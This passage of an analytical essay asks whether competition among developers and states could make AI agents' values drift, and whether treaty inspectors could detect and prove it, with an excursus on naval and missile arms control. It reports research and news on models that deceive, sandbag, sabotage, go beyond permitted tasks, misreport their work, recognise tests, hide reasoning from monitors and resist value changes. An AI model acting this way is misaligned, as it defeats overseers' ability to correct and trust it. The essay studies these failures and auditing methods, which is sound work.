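Boudry and Friederich's comparison with dog breeding works best if the breeders are free to choose. Someone who likes gentle dogs can keep breeding them while a neighbour breeds fierce ones, but an AI developer whose careful agents earn less may run out of money. Boudry and Friederich answer this problem with examples from other industries. Airlines compete for passengers who care about safety, and flying has become much safer. Pan Am went bankrupt partly because the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed its poor security and led to costly settlements. Nuclear power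 has also become one of the safest sources of energy.

They attribute these results to customers who want safety, strict regulation and liability laws, so the examples show that competition can be safe when institutions make it safe. The examples also involve harms that are hard to miss. When a plane crashes, the airline's own customers die and the crash is widely reported. An AI agent's misconduct may instead benefit its customer and harm someone else.

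Suppose a less scrupulous agent earns its user an extra 3 on every 100 of work but causes 5 of harm on average. Compared with using a careful agent, the user is 2 worse off if the harm falls on them, but 3 better off if it falls on strangers. Courts could correct this by making users pay for more than 60% of the harm. In a country whose courts recovered only 40%, users would still be 1 better off with the less scrupulous agent.

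The nuclear example also shows that safety rules can hold back the industry they govern. States have so far accepted that disadvantage, as Assadi noted, but it is unclear whether they would accept it for AI, which may matter much more to their economic and military power.

Another possible objection is that developers do not understand what goes on inside their systems, so their selection is effectively blind. Boudry and Friederich reply that farmers bred plants and animals for thousands of years without knowing about DNA, and that their selection was not blind even though it sometimes produced poisonous potatoes. This reply is fair for traits a breeder can observe, such as whether a dog bites. But an agent disposed to seize resources when nobody can stop it may never have had the chance to do so, in which case its developers may not have seen the disposition.

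An agent might also work out what its developers are selecting for and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich answer that an agent with a reason to hide must already be selfish, so deception cannot explain how selfishness arose. Selection could explain it only if each generation were slightly more selfish than the last without the developers noticing and reacting. Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect that.

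### Whether generosity spreads among AI agents

Some researchers have tried to observe selection directly by running small populations of AI agents through several generations. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) uses a game in which twelve language-model agents start with 10 units each. In every round the agents pair up, and one agent in each pair decides how much to give the other, which receives twice that amount. No two agents meet again, so givers cannot expect repayment from the agent they helped. But they can see how much the receiver gave to its last partner, how much that partner had given before, and so on for up to three rounds.

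After twelve rounds, the richer half of the agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write their own, and the game starts again. An agent that keeps its units does better in the short run, so one might expect ten generations of this selection to eliminate generosity.

Average wealth rose over the generations among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell in all five runs with GPT-4o, and changed little on average with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Cooperation never developed in two of the five Claude runs, where the first generation gave away 44% and 47% of its units on average. In the three successful runs, the first generation gave away 50%, 53% and 54%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation develops only if the first generation's giving exceeds some threshold, though five runs are too few to establish one.

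Selection was probably only part of the cause. The more generous agents tended to survive in six generations of Claude's best run and in two generations of GPT-4o's. But new Claude agents were also often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. This difference between new agents and survivors falls under the transmission term of the Price equation, and a treaty that regulated only which agents multiply would not address it.

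Vallinder and Hughes then let agents punish one another by giving up some of their own units to destroy twice as many of the receiver's. Claude's agents did this in 0.06% of encounters and became richer on average than without the option, while Gemini's did it in 14.29% and became much poorer. An enforcement rule that helps one population of agents may therefore harm another, which is a problem for anyone drafting a single rule for every country's agents.

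All the agents in a run used the same model, and the game may appear more often in some models' training data than in others'. The experiment still shows that the same survival rule can push different models in opposite directions.

Contests that someone must win may favour deception over honesty. *Evolving Deception* (2026) found that agents that improved their strategies only to win drifted towards deception. Gemini's and Qwen's scores on the paper's measure of deception both rose to a peak of 0.82. Deceptive strategies also carried over better to other competitive settings. Agents steered towards honesty could win too, but they needed more elaborate rhetoric. If honesty also takes more effort in real markets, a developer that insists on it is at a disadvantage unless customers can tell honest agents from deceptive ones.

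### How harmful beliefs can spread by passing tests

Developers test whether AI systems behave well, so they select for more than winning. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) uses simulated models, not real AI systems, to examine what happens when such tests determine which models are copied. Each model holds a set of "beliefs", each with a test score and a true value, which may be negative. Models with higher average test scores leave more copies, while true value has no direct effect on copying.

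Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it scores well but does harm. Let ρ be the correlation between score and value, which is higher when the tests are better. If both follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the share of deceptive beliefs before any selection is

R = 1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

The share is 25% when the tests are useless (ρ = 0), about 17% when ρ is 0.5, and 10% when ρ is 0.8. Only perfect tests reduce it to zero.

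When the tests were useless, selection raised the deceptive share from 25% to an average of 34.7% over 50 runs. But the average true value stayed close to zero, so harmful beliefs had not become more common overall. Harmful beliefs that passed the tests had partly replaced those that failed. This is still a problem for an inspector, because the population looks better but does about as much harm as before.

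Giving more weight to the tests hardly helped. Stronger selection made the population settle sooner, but the deceptive share ended between 19% and 21.4% at every strength Eicher tried in this part of the study. Only better tests reduced it much. In a version with random changes to beliefs in each generation, strong selection raised the average test score to 0.96, compared with 0.70 without those changes. The average true value did not improve, measuring −0.058 under weak selection and −0.083 under strong selection.

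One of the study's more alarming results is easy to misread. When 10% of beliefs came from a cluster designed to be deceptive, 31.8% of the final beliefs were deceptive. The final figure also counts harmful, high-scoring beliefs from the other clusters, however, so the deceptive share did not simply triple.

Eicher also tested remedies. Replacing test questions to target common deceptive beliefs slightly lowered the average true value when done alone. Steadily improving the evaluators cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. Combining both in a population whose beliefs also changed at random cut the share by 8.7 points and raised true value with no clear loss in scores. Eicher did not test the measures in pairs, so it is unclear which were necessary.

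These results partly answer Boudry and Friederich's point about deception. In the simulation, harmful beliefs that look good become more common because the tests cannot distinguish them from the rest, even though no model pretends to be good or wants to survive. This can happen even when every developer wants well-behaved systems.

Simulations cannot show, however, how often this happens in real markets. In all three studies, the researchers decided in advance what would count as success: wealth, winning or a test score. In a market, customers, investors, courts and regulators together decide what counts as success, and most of the difficulty is finding out what they reward. Customers may abandon a product after a scandal, and developers may redesign it, but in Eicher's simulation a model never loses customers because of a harmful belief, however much damage the belief does.

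### How traits pass from one model to the next

Selection also requires inheritance, which AI systems clearly have in the ordinary sense. Developers often make a new version by training an old one further, so most of the old version's tendencies are likely to carry over. They may also train one model on text another wrote, which might pass on traits that nobody can see in the text.

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They then trained a "student" model on only the outputs that consisted entirely of numbers. This training made the student more likely to name cats when asked for its favourite animal. If harmful traits spread as easily, inspectors who read every line of a developer's training data could still miss them.

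Later work suggests that the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with smaller models that anyone can download. The original experiments on such models had used LoRA, a training method that requires less computing power because it leaves the model's existing parameters unchanged and trains a small set of new ones. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was usually strongest when this set was medium-sized and disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters.

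The effect also depended on a familiar context. In one experiment, the student of a teacher model that favored wolves was trained with a standing instruction telling it that it was a model called Qwen. When tested with the same instruction, it mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9% before training. Without the instruction, the figure was 12.9%. When both training and testing used an instruction that called the model ChatGPT, the figure was 97.9%.

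Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unreliable way to transmit behaviour. They could not examine the training methods behind OpenAI's models, where Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably, so it may be more reliable in those models. A fondness for wolves is also very different from a disposition to seize resources, so results for one may not hold for the other. For now, an inspector probably has more reason to worry about ordinary inheritance, in which a developer keeps the whole model and retrains part of its behaviour.

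### What AI companies have done with badly behaved models

In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, because the new version flattered users. The case supports both sides. The flattering model was released, and because people often like flattery, a company that followed its customers' reactions might end up with such a model. But OpenAI withdrew the update once the problem was obvious. Flattery is fairly easy to notice, and a trait that rarely appeared might have lasted much longer.

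In a later case, in September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned October launch. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the company's own testing had revealed more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor and a tendency to go beyond its permitted tasks. The model sometimes gave a false account of what it had done.

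This is good evidence for domestication. Despite close competition, OpenAI held back a model after finding an unwanted disposition in it, on the same day that its rival Anthropic released a new model. But the tests also show how an unwanted disposition can come with one that customers want. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was less "lazy" than before when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI had to choose between making it more persistent and preventing unsafe or unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off".

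Customers who pay for persistence could therefore favour overstepping without wanting it. Eicher describes a similar effect, which geneticists call linkage, in the simulated populations, where low-scoring beliefs can spread by being tied to high-scoring ones. The effect would matter less in AI systems if developers learned to train persistence and obedience separately.

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* says that OpenAI also planned to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions. Shelving Astra stopped one version from spreading, but later versions could still inherit whatever the new training failed to remove.

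GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, about two and a half to seven weeks after the planned October launch. The delay was a small sacrifice compared with the disadvantages that the case for a singleton assumes. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes intense competition with Anthropic for business customers, and reports that the new model beat Anthropic's best on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also opens with better results on demanding tasks and lower costs. This emphasis suggests that OpenAI thinks performance and price sell its models, though it doesn't show that the company lowered its standards.

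Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released, more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Part of the difference may be in ability rather than disposition, since a model that cannot carry out an attack might do so if it could.

### How strong selection is among models, developers and states

Selection is probably strongest among models. Developers constantly make new versions and decide which to copy, and one decision can put a version into millions of conversations. This selection favours what developers test for and customers notice, so the bad dispositions most likely to spread are those that neither group can easily see, or that come with something customers want. The evidence does not show that selection generally favours bad dispositions.

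Selection in the strict sense is much weaker among developers. Only a few companies build the most advanced systems, and they rarely go out of business. If one of five failed, that would be little evidence about which values succeed. However, developers can change their own policies under pressure. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Its policy became less restrictive without a less careful company replacing it.

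If fear of falling behind was the reason, this was the kind of anticipation that Bostrom expects to work faster than selection. One policy change cannot establish that, and OpenAI went the other way a few months later when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Doing so evidently did not ruin the company, which was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion when the next version came out. In September the heads of both companies also called for the whole industry to slow development. That is what one would expect from people who want to slow down but are afraid to do it alone, although such calls are easy to make.

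States disappear even less often than companies do, so there is little evidence that competition currently selects among them by how they treat AI. They matter more because they write the rules under which developers compete. Asianet Newsable reports that Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. Boudry and Friederich would count this as the kind of pressure that keeps a technology tame. But states also buy weapons, and an army that fears a rival's systems may select for qualities that no civilian regulator would allow. An agent that failed the kind of check Florida wants could also still multiply in countries that don't require one.

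## Can dispositions be measured well enough to enforce a treaty?

OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra on a suspicion because it didn't have to persuade anyone else. A government that accuses another of letting its AI agents' values drift has to persuade countries that may not want to believe it, and then ask them to impose a penalty.

Evidence used to enforce a treaty has to meet a higher standard than evidence used to inform a developer. Experts from the accused country must be able to repeat the test and get the same result. They must also accept that the result came from the agent's own disposition rather than something the testers did, and that their country really uses the agent, which signed hardware records might show. Each side has to see enough of the evidence to judge it without learning how to copy the other's model. Accusations also have to be right often enough to justify punishment.

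Competitors sometimes test one another's systems. Anthropic has tested a rival company's models for harmful tendencies in simulated high-stakes situations. It wanted to find the most worrying things the models might try, and set aside how often such situations would arise. This is a sensible way to look for dangers, but it does not produce a rate of misconduct that a treaty could limit.

### Why most accusations could be false

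Suppose 1% of systems are bad, and an audit flags 90% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 systems, it would flag 90 of the 100 bad ones and 495 of the 9,900 good ones. Only about 15% of the 585 flagged systems would be bad. That is still about 15 times the rate inspectors would get by choosing systems at random, so the audit would help them decide where to look more closely.

Catching the last ten bad systems would barely improve the figure, because false alarms affect it far more. For 95% of accusations to be right, the audit could wrongly flag only about one good system in 2,000. If a second audit of the 585 made mistakes independently of the first, it would flag 81 bad systems and about 25 good ones, so about 77% of the remaining accusations would be right. But the mistakes may well be correlated, because a good system that looks strange to one auditor may also look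 strange to the next.

Inspectors could also audit only where they already had reason for suspicion. If whistleblowers' reports led them to a group in which 20% of the systems were bad, about 82% of the same audit's accusations would be correct.

### What blind audits have found

Researchers test auditing methods with a game in which one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and a second team, not told what it is, tries to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues, three of four auditing teams found the model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the way its training rewarded it.

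Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes giving the same model to AI auditors. A single auditor found the objective 13% of the time, and pooling many auditors' findings raised this to 42%. Anthropic had used this game to develop the auditors, so they might do worse on a new one. Reading the model's internal computations and searching its training data were key to the auditors' success, and a government might not let a rival do either.

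Another of Anthropic's agents wrote tests for behaviours that researchers had named in advance. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. This task is closer to what inspectors would do, because a treaty can list the dispositions it forbids. Most of the failures involved subtle or rare behaviours, though, and drift might well begin with those.

*AuditBench* contains 56 models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and does not admit it when asked. An AI auditor investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right. The auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best additional tool. On the hardest group of models, its success rate averaged 22.2% across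 all the tools. A tribunal would not accept a list of ten guesses as an accusation. Every model tested had a hidden behaviour, so these figures also do not show how often the auditor would accuse a model that had none.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and added two benign ones. Bowman, who did not know which was which, worked with an automated auditor and identified all five correctly within two hours. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. The automated auditor alone would have caught only one saboteur.

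These saboteurs had no training in concealment. The models mostly behaved normally outside tasks resembling Anthropic's own work, but Bowman had the advantage that the company knew what that work looked like and could build realistic tests. Foreign inspectors would lack that advantage. To audit another country's military agents, they might need equally realistic military tasks, which that country would be very reluctant to describe.

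The UK AI Security Institute led a harder game, with less encouraging results. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how auditors tried to find out which of five models were concealing their abilities. In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could question the models, study their answers and examine their internal computations. They classified one model correctly and wrongly accused all three benign ones. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than expected from coin tosses.

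False accusations at this rate would defeat deterrence. Under Lippitz and Strait's condition, with the same values as before, compliance is no longer worthwhile once inspectors wrongly accuse more than 75% of honest parties, even if they catch every violation. Three false accusations are too few to establish such a rate, especially as the opposing team was trying to cause them, but a country that wanted to discredit inspections might try the same thing.

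Taylor and colleagues caution that results from so few models cannot provide statistical guarantees. To be 95% confident that an audit wrongly flags fewer than one good system in 2,000, researchers would have to run it on about 6,000 good systems without any false alarms. At 32 hours per system, as in the first phase, that would take one person about 100 years of full-time work, so AI auditors would have to do most of it.

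It was easier to stop models from concealing their ability than to prove that they were doing so. Training on a single correct answer to a task restored full performance in every model that had done this. Some benign models also improved, so improvement could not reliably support an accusation. A treaty could instead require this training for every system. The method would be harder to apply to values, because the parties would first have to agree on the correct answers.

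### Reading traits inside a model

As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can average the activations for answers that show a trait, such as flattery, and subtract the average for answers that do not. The result is a *persona vector*, and the more closely later activations align with its direction, the more of the trait the model is probably showing. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that software can derive such a vector from a plain-language description of the trait. Negotiators could therefore agree on a description and let each country derive the vector for its own models.

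*The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures how far a model has moved from its normal character as a helpful assistant. In a conversation with a simulated user in emotional distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted from that character and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping the model's activations within a safe range reduced the problem. Inspectors could take the same measurement on each new version of an agent to see whether its starting point had moved.

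Testers could not easily use internal measurements to compare countries' models, because different models have different internal representations, and a reading of 3 in one may not mean the same as a 3 in another. The methods also make mistakes that would matter in a dispute. In the game that Taylor and colleagues ran, internal measurements correctly indicated deception in one model, but harmless oddities in other models set off false alarms. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that used a model's internals did worse than the best external tools. One method, meant to make models more honest, often led them to admit to faults they did not have, and an accused country could fairly say that the testers had created such a confession.

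### Whether models have values to measure

All this would be easier if each model had a single consistent set of preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that large models increasingly do. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made the models choose one of each pair. They then assigned every outcome x an average utility μₓ and a spread σₓ, so that

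P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, the model should choose the better outcome about 76% of the time.

This described the larger models' choices well. The largest models preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, or the reverse, in less than 1% of triples, compared with 25% for a model choosing at random. Larger models also had more similar preferences and were more opposed to having their values changed. Some models tended to favour outcomes in which AIs like themselves multiplied, though larger models were generally more averse to gaining power by force. If inspectors could fit these utilities when a treaty began and again ten years later, they could measure drift directly.

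But the measurements depend heavily on how testers ask the questions. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave the same model similar choices with the option of expressing no preference, and it took that option for every pair of countries. In their other experiments, reversing the order of the answer options or changing the answer format often shifted a model's stated opinions by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. A hostile inspector could choose whichever format made a rival's agents look worst. The parties could prevent this by fixing the format in advance, as Khan and colleagues recommend for research, but they would still have to agree on which format measured the agents' values.

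The neutral answers do not prove that GPT-4o has no preference, since training may have taught it to give them. A better test is whether preferences affect what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models, and these predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked the models for essays, translations and other writing, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Work for an outcome the model had ranked highly beat work for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the model to try hard produced the better work 76.8% of the time.

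So a model can rank outcomes consistently without working harder for the ones it prefers, but its rankings are still related to some of what it does. Zhou and Ackerman cite another study in which models' preferences matched their advice on charitable donations and the requests they refused. The models in their own study also did worse work for causes most people would consider harmful. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) gave models choices with uncertain results and found that preferences inferred from those choices described later actions substantially better than the models' stated preferences did.

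This evidence favours a treaty standard based on what agents do in realistic tasks over one based on what they say they prefer. Replacing inspectors' questions with a single utility score would be premature. Models may also be unreliable judges of what people want. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) reports that when models were asked how much a person would pay for various items, no single utility function could reproduce their answers. An AI auditor that estimated how much a treaty's negotiators cared about each aim might be similarly inconsistent.

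### Agents that recognise a test

Realistic tasks help only if agents behave in them as they do at work. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored higher than the company's older ones.

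The study measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, which does not show that they look for tests unprompted or change their behaviour. Some models do at least raise the question themselves. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. They also cite Anthropic's report that the rate of such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training.

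An agent that never mentions a test may still have recognised it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the activations of six models differed between tests and ordinary conversations, yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign that it had recognised a test. A model was hardly any more likely to mention a test when the internal signal was stronger. They also report that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether one leading model was misaligned, because the model remarked so often that it was being tested that the results were unreliable. Treaty inspectors in that position could not determine whether a country had complied.

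Drift could even look like progress if agents get better at recognising tests. Suppose that when a treaty begins, agents misbehave in 1% of real cases and recognise 20% of tests, in which they always behave well. Inspectors will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.8%. If years later the agents misbehave in 2% of real cases but recognise 80% of tests, inspectors will measure 0.4%, half the original figure, even though the real rate has doubled.

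Inspectors have some possible remedies. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed its safety-related behaviour. Inspectors could suppress that representation and see whether an agent behaved worse, though the accused country might again blame the alteration for any change. They could also examine records of real work, where there is no test to recognise, but those records would contain users' secrets.

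Agents' written reasoning is another source of evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says this reasoning has become less dependable as evidence. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include anything incriminating. Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so they show what Astra can do under instruction but reveal much less about what it tends to do.

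OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than Sol overall. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. A rival government would want to know how much of the difference came from better conduct and how much, if any, from less revealing reasoning. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning.

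Competition may make this problem worse. Fortune (2026) reports that safety experts were alarmed by looped Transformers, a design OpenAI used in Astra. They worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until people could no longer follow their models' reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning. A treaty could adopt such a standard, and inspectors would probably find it easier to check a model's design than its values.

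### How many trials a slow shift takes

Suppose inspectors want to know whether the rate of bad conduct has risen from 1% to 2%. They accept a 5% chance of announcing a difference where there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of noticing a real one (the power). The number of trials they need in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Telling a 2% rate of misconduct from a 1% rate requires about 2,300 trials per group. That rises to about 163,000 for telling 1.1% from 1%, because the change is smaller, and to about 235,000 for telling 0.02% from 0.01%, because the misconduct is rarer.

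A large developer could run this many trials. OpenAI's simulation had 54,000 tasks, and with that many trials per group, inspectors could tell a rate of 1% from one of about 1.2%. But the formula assumes that trials are independent, and conversations that start alike may end alike. Treutlein and colleagues generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions, or about three per instruction. If the correlation between conversations from the same instruction were 0.5, inspectors would need about 4,600 trials instead of 2,300.

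The choice of baseline matters even more. A rise from 1% to 2% over ten years is less than 0.01 percentage points a month, and detecting one month's change would take over 20 million trials per group. Comparing the latest agents with stored copies of the originals would take only 2,300 trials per group to detect the whole ten-year change. Inspectors who made that comparison every month would run 120 tests and should expect about six false alarms if nothing had changed. A stricter threshold that kept the chance of any false alarm in ten years below 5% would require about 5,600 trials per group each month.

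Sample size is therefore a manageable problem for inspectors with good access. Comparing results over ten years is harder because the agents will take on new kinds of work and old test questions may leak into their training data. Inspectors must also sample the whole population in proportion to how much each type of agent is used, which requires an accurate register of the agents every country is running.

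The audit by Treutlein and colleagues gives another reason for doubt. Two of the three saboteurs had average scores no worse than those of the benign models, because all the models misbehaved erratically, which masked the sabotage. Bowman caught the two by reading the most suspicious transcripts, some of which contained explicit statements of intent to sabotage. A gross hidden goal can leave evidence like this, which a rival's experts could judge for themselves. Slow drift may leave only a change in the average score, which was the least informative measure in this audit.

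There is evidence that auditors with extensive access can often find a major goal in a particular model if the model is not good at hiding it. There is much less evidence that anyone could detect a slow shift in values across a population of AI agents and prove it to a rival. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath (2025) measured the size and timing of changes in the values a model expresses during the later stages of its training. They also found that different training algorithms could produce different values from the same data, so inspectors who checked only the data would miss some changes. Their method follows a model through training, which a developer can do easily but a foreign inspector could do only with the developer's help.

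None of the blind audits tested for slow change, but researchers could design one that does. One team would either gradually alter a population of agents over dozens of versions or leave it alone, and a second team would have to say whether the agents had changed and roughly when.

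## What happens to competition when a treaty limits only some quantities?

If inspectors cannot prove that a rival's agents have slowly changed, governments will probably limit things they can count instead, such as chips and training runs. Developers and states will still want to win, so they will look for advantages the treaty does not cover, and they may find them in the agents' dispositions.

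### Why people neglect work that nobody measures

Economists have studied a similar problem with pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not cover.

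In a simple version of the model, a worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. An extra unit of the measured task is worth B₁ to the employer, and an extra unit of the unmeasured task is worth B₂. Let s be the amount of the unmeasured task that the worker gives up for each extra unit of the measured one. (In the paper's notation, s is C₁₂/C₂₂, where C is the worker's cost of effort.) If the employer can measure the first task without error, the best rate of pay for it is

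B₁ − sB₂

If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 8 and s is 0.5, the best rate is 6, although each unit of the measured task is worth 10. If B₂ were 24, the best rate would be −2, and the employer should discourage a useful task because it takes too much effort away from a more useful one. Some tasks help each other, which makes s negative. If s is −0.5 and B₂ is 8, the best rate is 14.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider workers who find the two tasks equally tiring and so do whichever pays more. Since the employer can pay a bonus only for the measured task, any bonus would end all work on the unmeasured one. The best contract is therefore a fixed wage, provided people will do some work without a bonus. Studies of the electronics industry fit the theory fairly well. Companies relied more on their own sales staff, and less on independent representatives, when individual sales were hard to measure.

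### What a cap does to the alternatives

A treaty usually caps one activity instead of rewarding another, but the reasoning is similar. Suppose a state has x battleships and y cruisers. Another cruiser adds 10 − y − sx to its power and costs 4 in the same units. The state keeps building cruisers until the gain equals the cost, which gives

y = 6 − sx

Let s be the number of extra cruisers a state builds for each battleship a treaty removes. If s is 0.5 and the state has six battleships and three cruisers, a treaty that cuts its battleships to two leads it to build two more cruisers. If the two kinds of ship are equally dangerous, the extra cruisers cancel half the benefit of the cut. If a cruiser is twice as dangerous as a battleship, they cancel all of it. In general, the cap reduces the total danger only if the harm from a battleship exceeds s times the harm from a cruiser. The example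 leaves out the money the state saves on battleships, which it could also spend on cruisers.

When cruisers are a poor substitute for battleships, s is close to zero and the cap hardly affects the number of cruisers. If cruisers depend on battleships, perhaps because they are useful mainly as escorts, s is negative. When s is −0.5, cutting battleships from six to two also cuts cruisers from nine to seven.

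A cap on all of a developer's chips might also limit research into better training methods, because that research needs chips too. *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, cites media reports that OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for experiments, not for training runs or answering users. A cap on the size of each training run would still let developers use that computing power to search for methods that need smaller runs.

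### Numbers and quality

In *Arms Races* (1958), the political scientist Samuel Huntington argues that disarmament agreements seldom disarm anyone, but instead close off one area of competition and push rivals into others. He distinguishes quantitative arms races, in which states build more of the weapons they already have, from qualitative ones, in which they replace those weapons with better ones. A limit on numbers encourages states to build better weapons, while a ban on new weapons encourages them to build more of the old ones.

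Improvements in quality can also make an old count meaningless. In 1908 Britain had 63 battleships of the older type and Germany had 26. But HMS *Dreadnought* had made those ships obsolete, and Britain had authorised only twelve ships of the new type and Germany nine. A treaty that preserved Britain's lead in older battleships would have been worth little to Britain.

Huntington preferred competition in quality to competition in numbers. A race in numbers places a growing burden on the population, and a state about to fall behind may decide to fight. New weapons give the weaker side another chance to compete, and rivals usually catch up because scientists in different countries tend to solve the same problem at about the same time. This pattern is less reassuring when the quality at issue is what AI agents want. Two countries whose agents become equally ruthless may remain evenly matched,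 but both will have lost the values the treaty was meant to protect.

He also observed that states agree most easily on narrow limits and on limits to weapons that have become less important. This is discouraging for anyone drafting an AI treaty, because governments may be most willing to cap a quantity just as it stops determining who wins.

### From battleships to cruisers

Huntington's example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Many people thought the battleship was already past its peak, which made it easier to limit. The treaty set the tonnage of the largest warships in the ratio 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan, with smaller shares for France and Italy, and largely halted their construction for ten years. *Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning, 1994) explains that the negotiators used tonnage because it was simple and because a ship's guns, speed and armour usually increased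 with its size.

The countries at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 could not agree on how many smaller warships each could have. France insisted on 90,000 tons of submarines, and Britain would not limit the cruisers and destroyers it needed to fight them. The treaty therefore limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but let every country build as many as it liked.

Cruisers had normally displaced between 6,000 and 7,500 tons. The American navy now wanted ships of the full 10,000 tons, with eight-inch guns, a speed of 35 knots and a range of 10,000 miles. Fitting all this under the limit left little weight for armour. American officers had already wanted big cruisers before the treaty. They admired Britain's 9,750-ton *Hawkins* class and proposed 10,000-ton ships in 1920. But Fanning thinks the halt in battleship construction made cruisers more important.

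The powers almost certainly noticed the shift, because they had argued about cruisers at the original conference. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to limit cruisers, but the London Naval Treaty did so in 1930, allowing the United States 18 heavy cruisers, Britain 15 and Japan 12. Cruisers are about as easy to count as battleships, but limiting them took eight years because the powers disagreed about how many each needed.

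### From launchers to warheads

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an interim agreement as part of SALT I, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and at sea for five years but did not limit how many warheads each missile carried.

In 1970, the United States began deploying missiles with several independently aimed warheads, known as MIRVs. By 1975 it had put Minuteman III missiles, with three warheads each, into 550 of its 1,054 land-based launchers. This raised the total number of warheads on its land-based missiles from 1,054 to 2,154. The new missiles on American submarines typically carried about ten warheads each.

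Both governments had foreseen this shift, and each had proposed a ban on MIRVs during the talks, on terms the other rejected. The freeze therefore did not start the shift, but it left extra warheads as the obvious way to expand their arsenals. An editor's note in a 1987 reprint of Huntington's essay suggests that the American lead backfired, because the Soviet Union copied the technology and made America's land-based missiles outdated.

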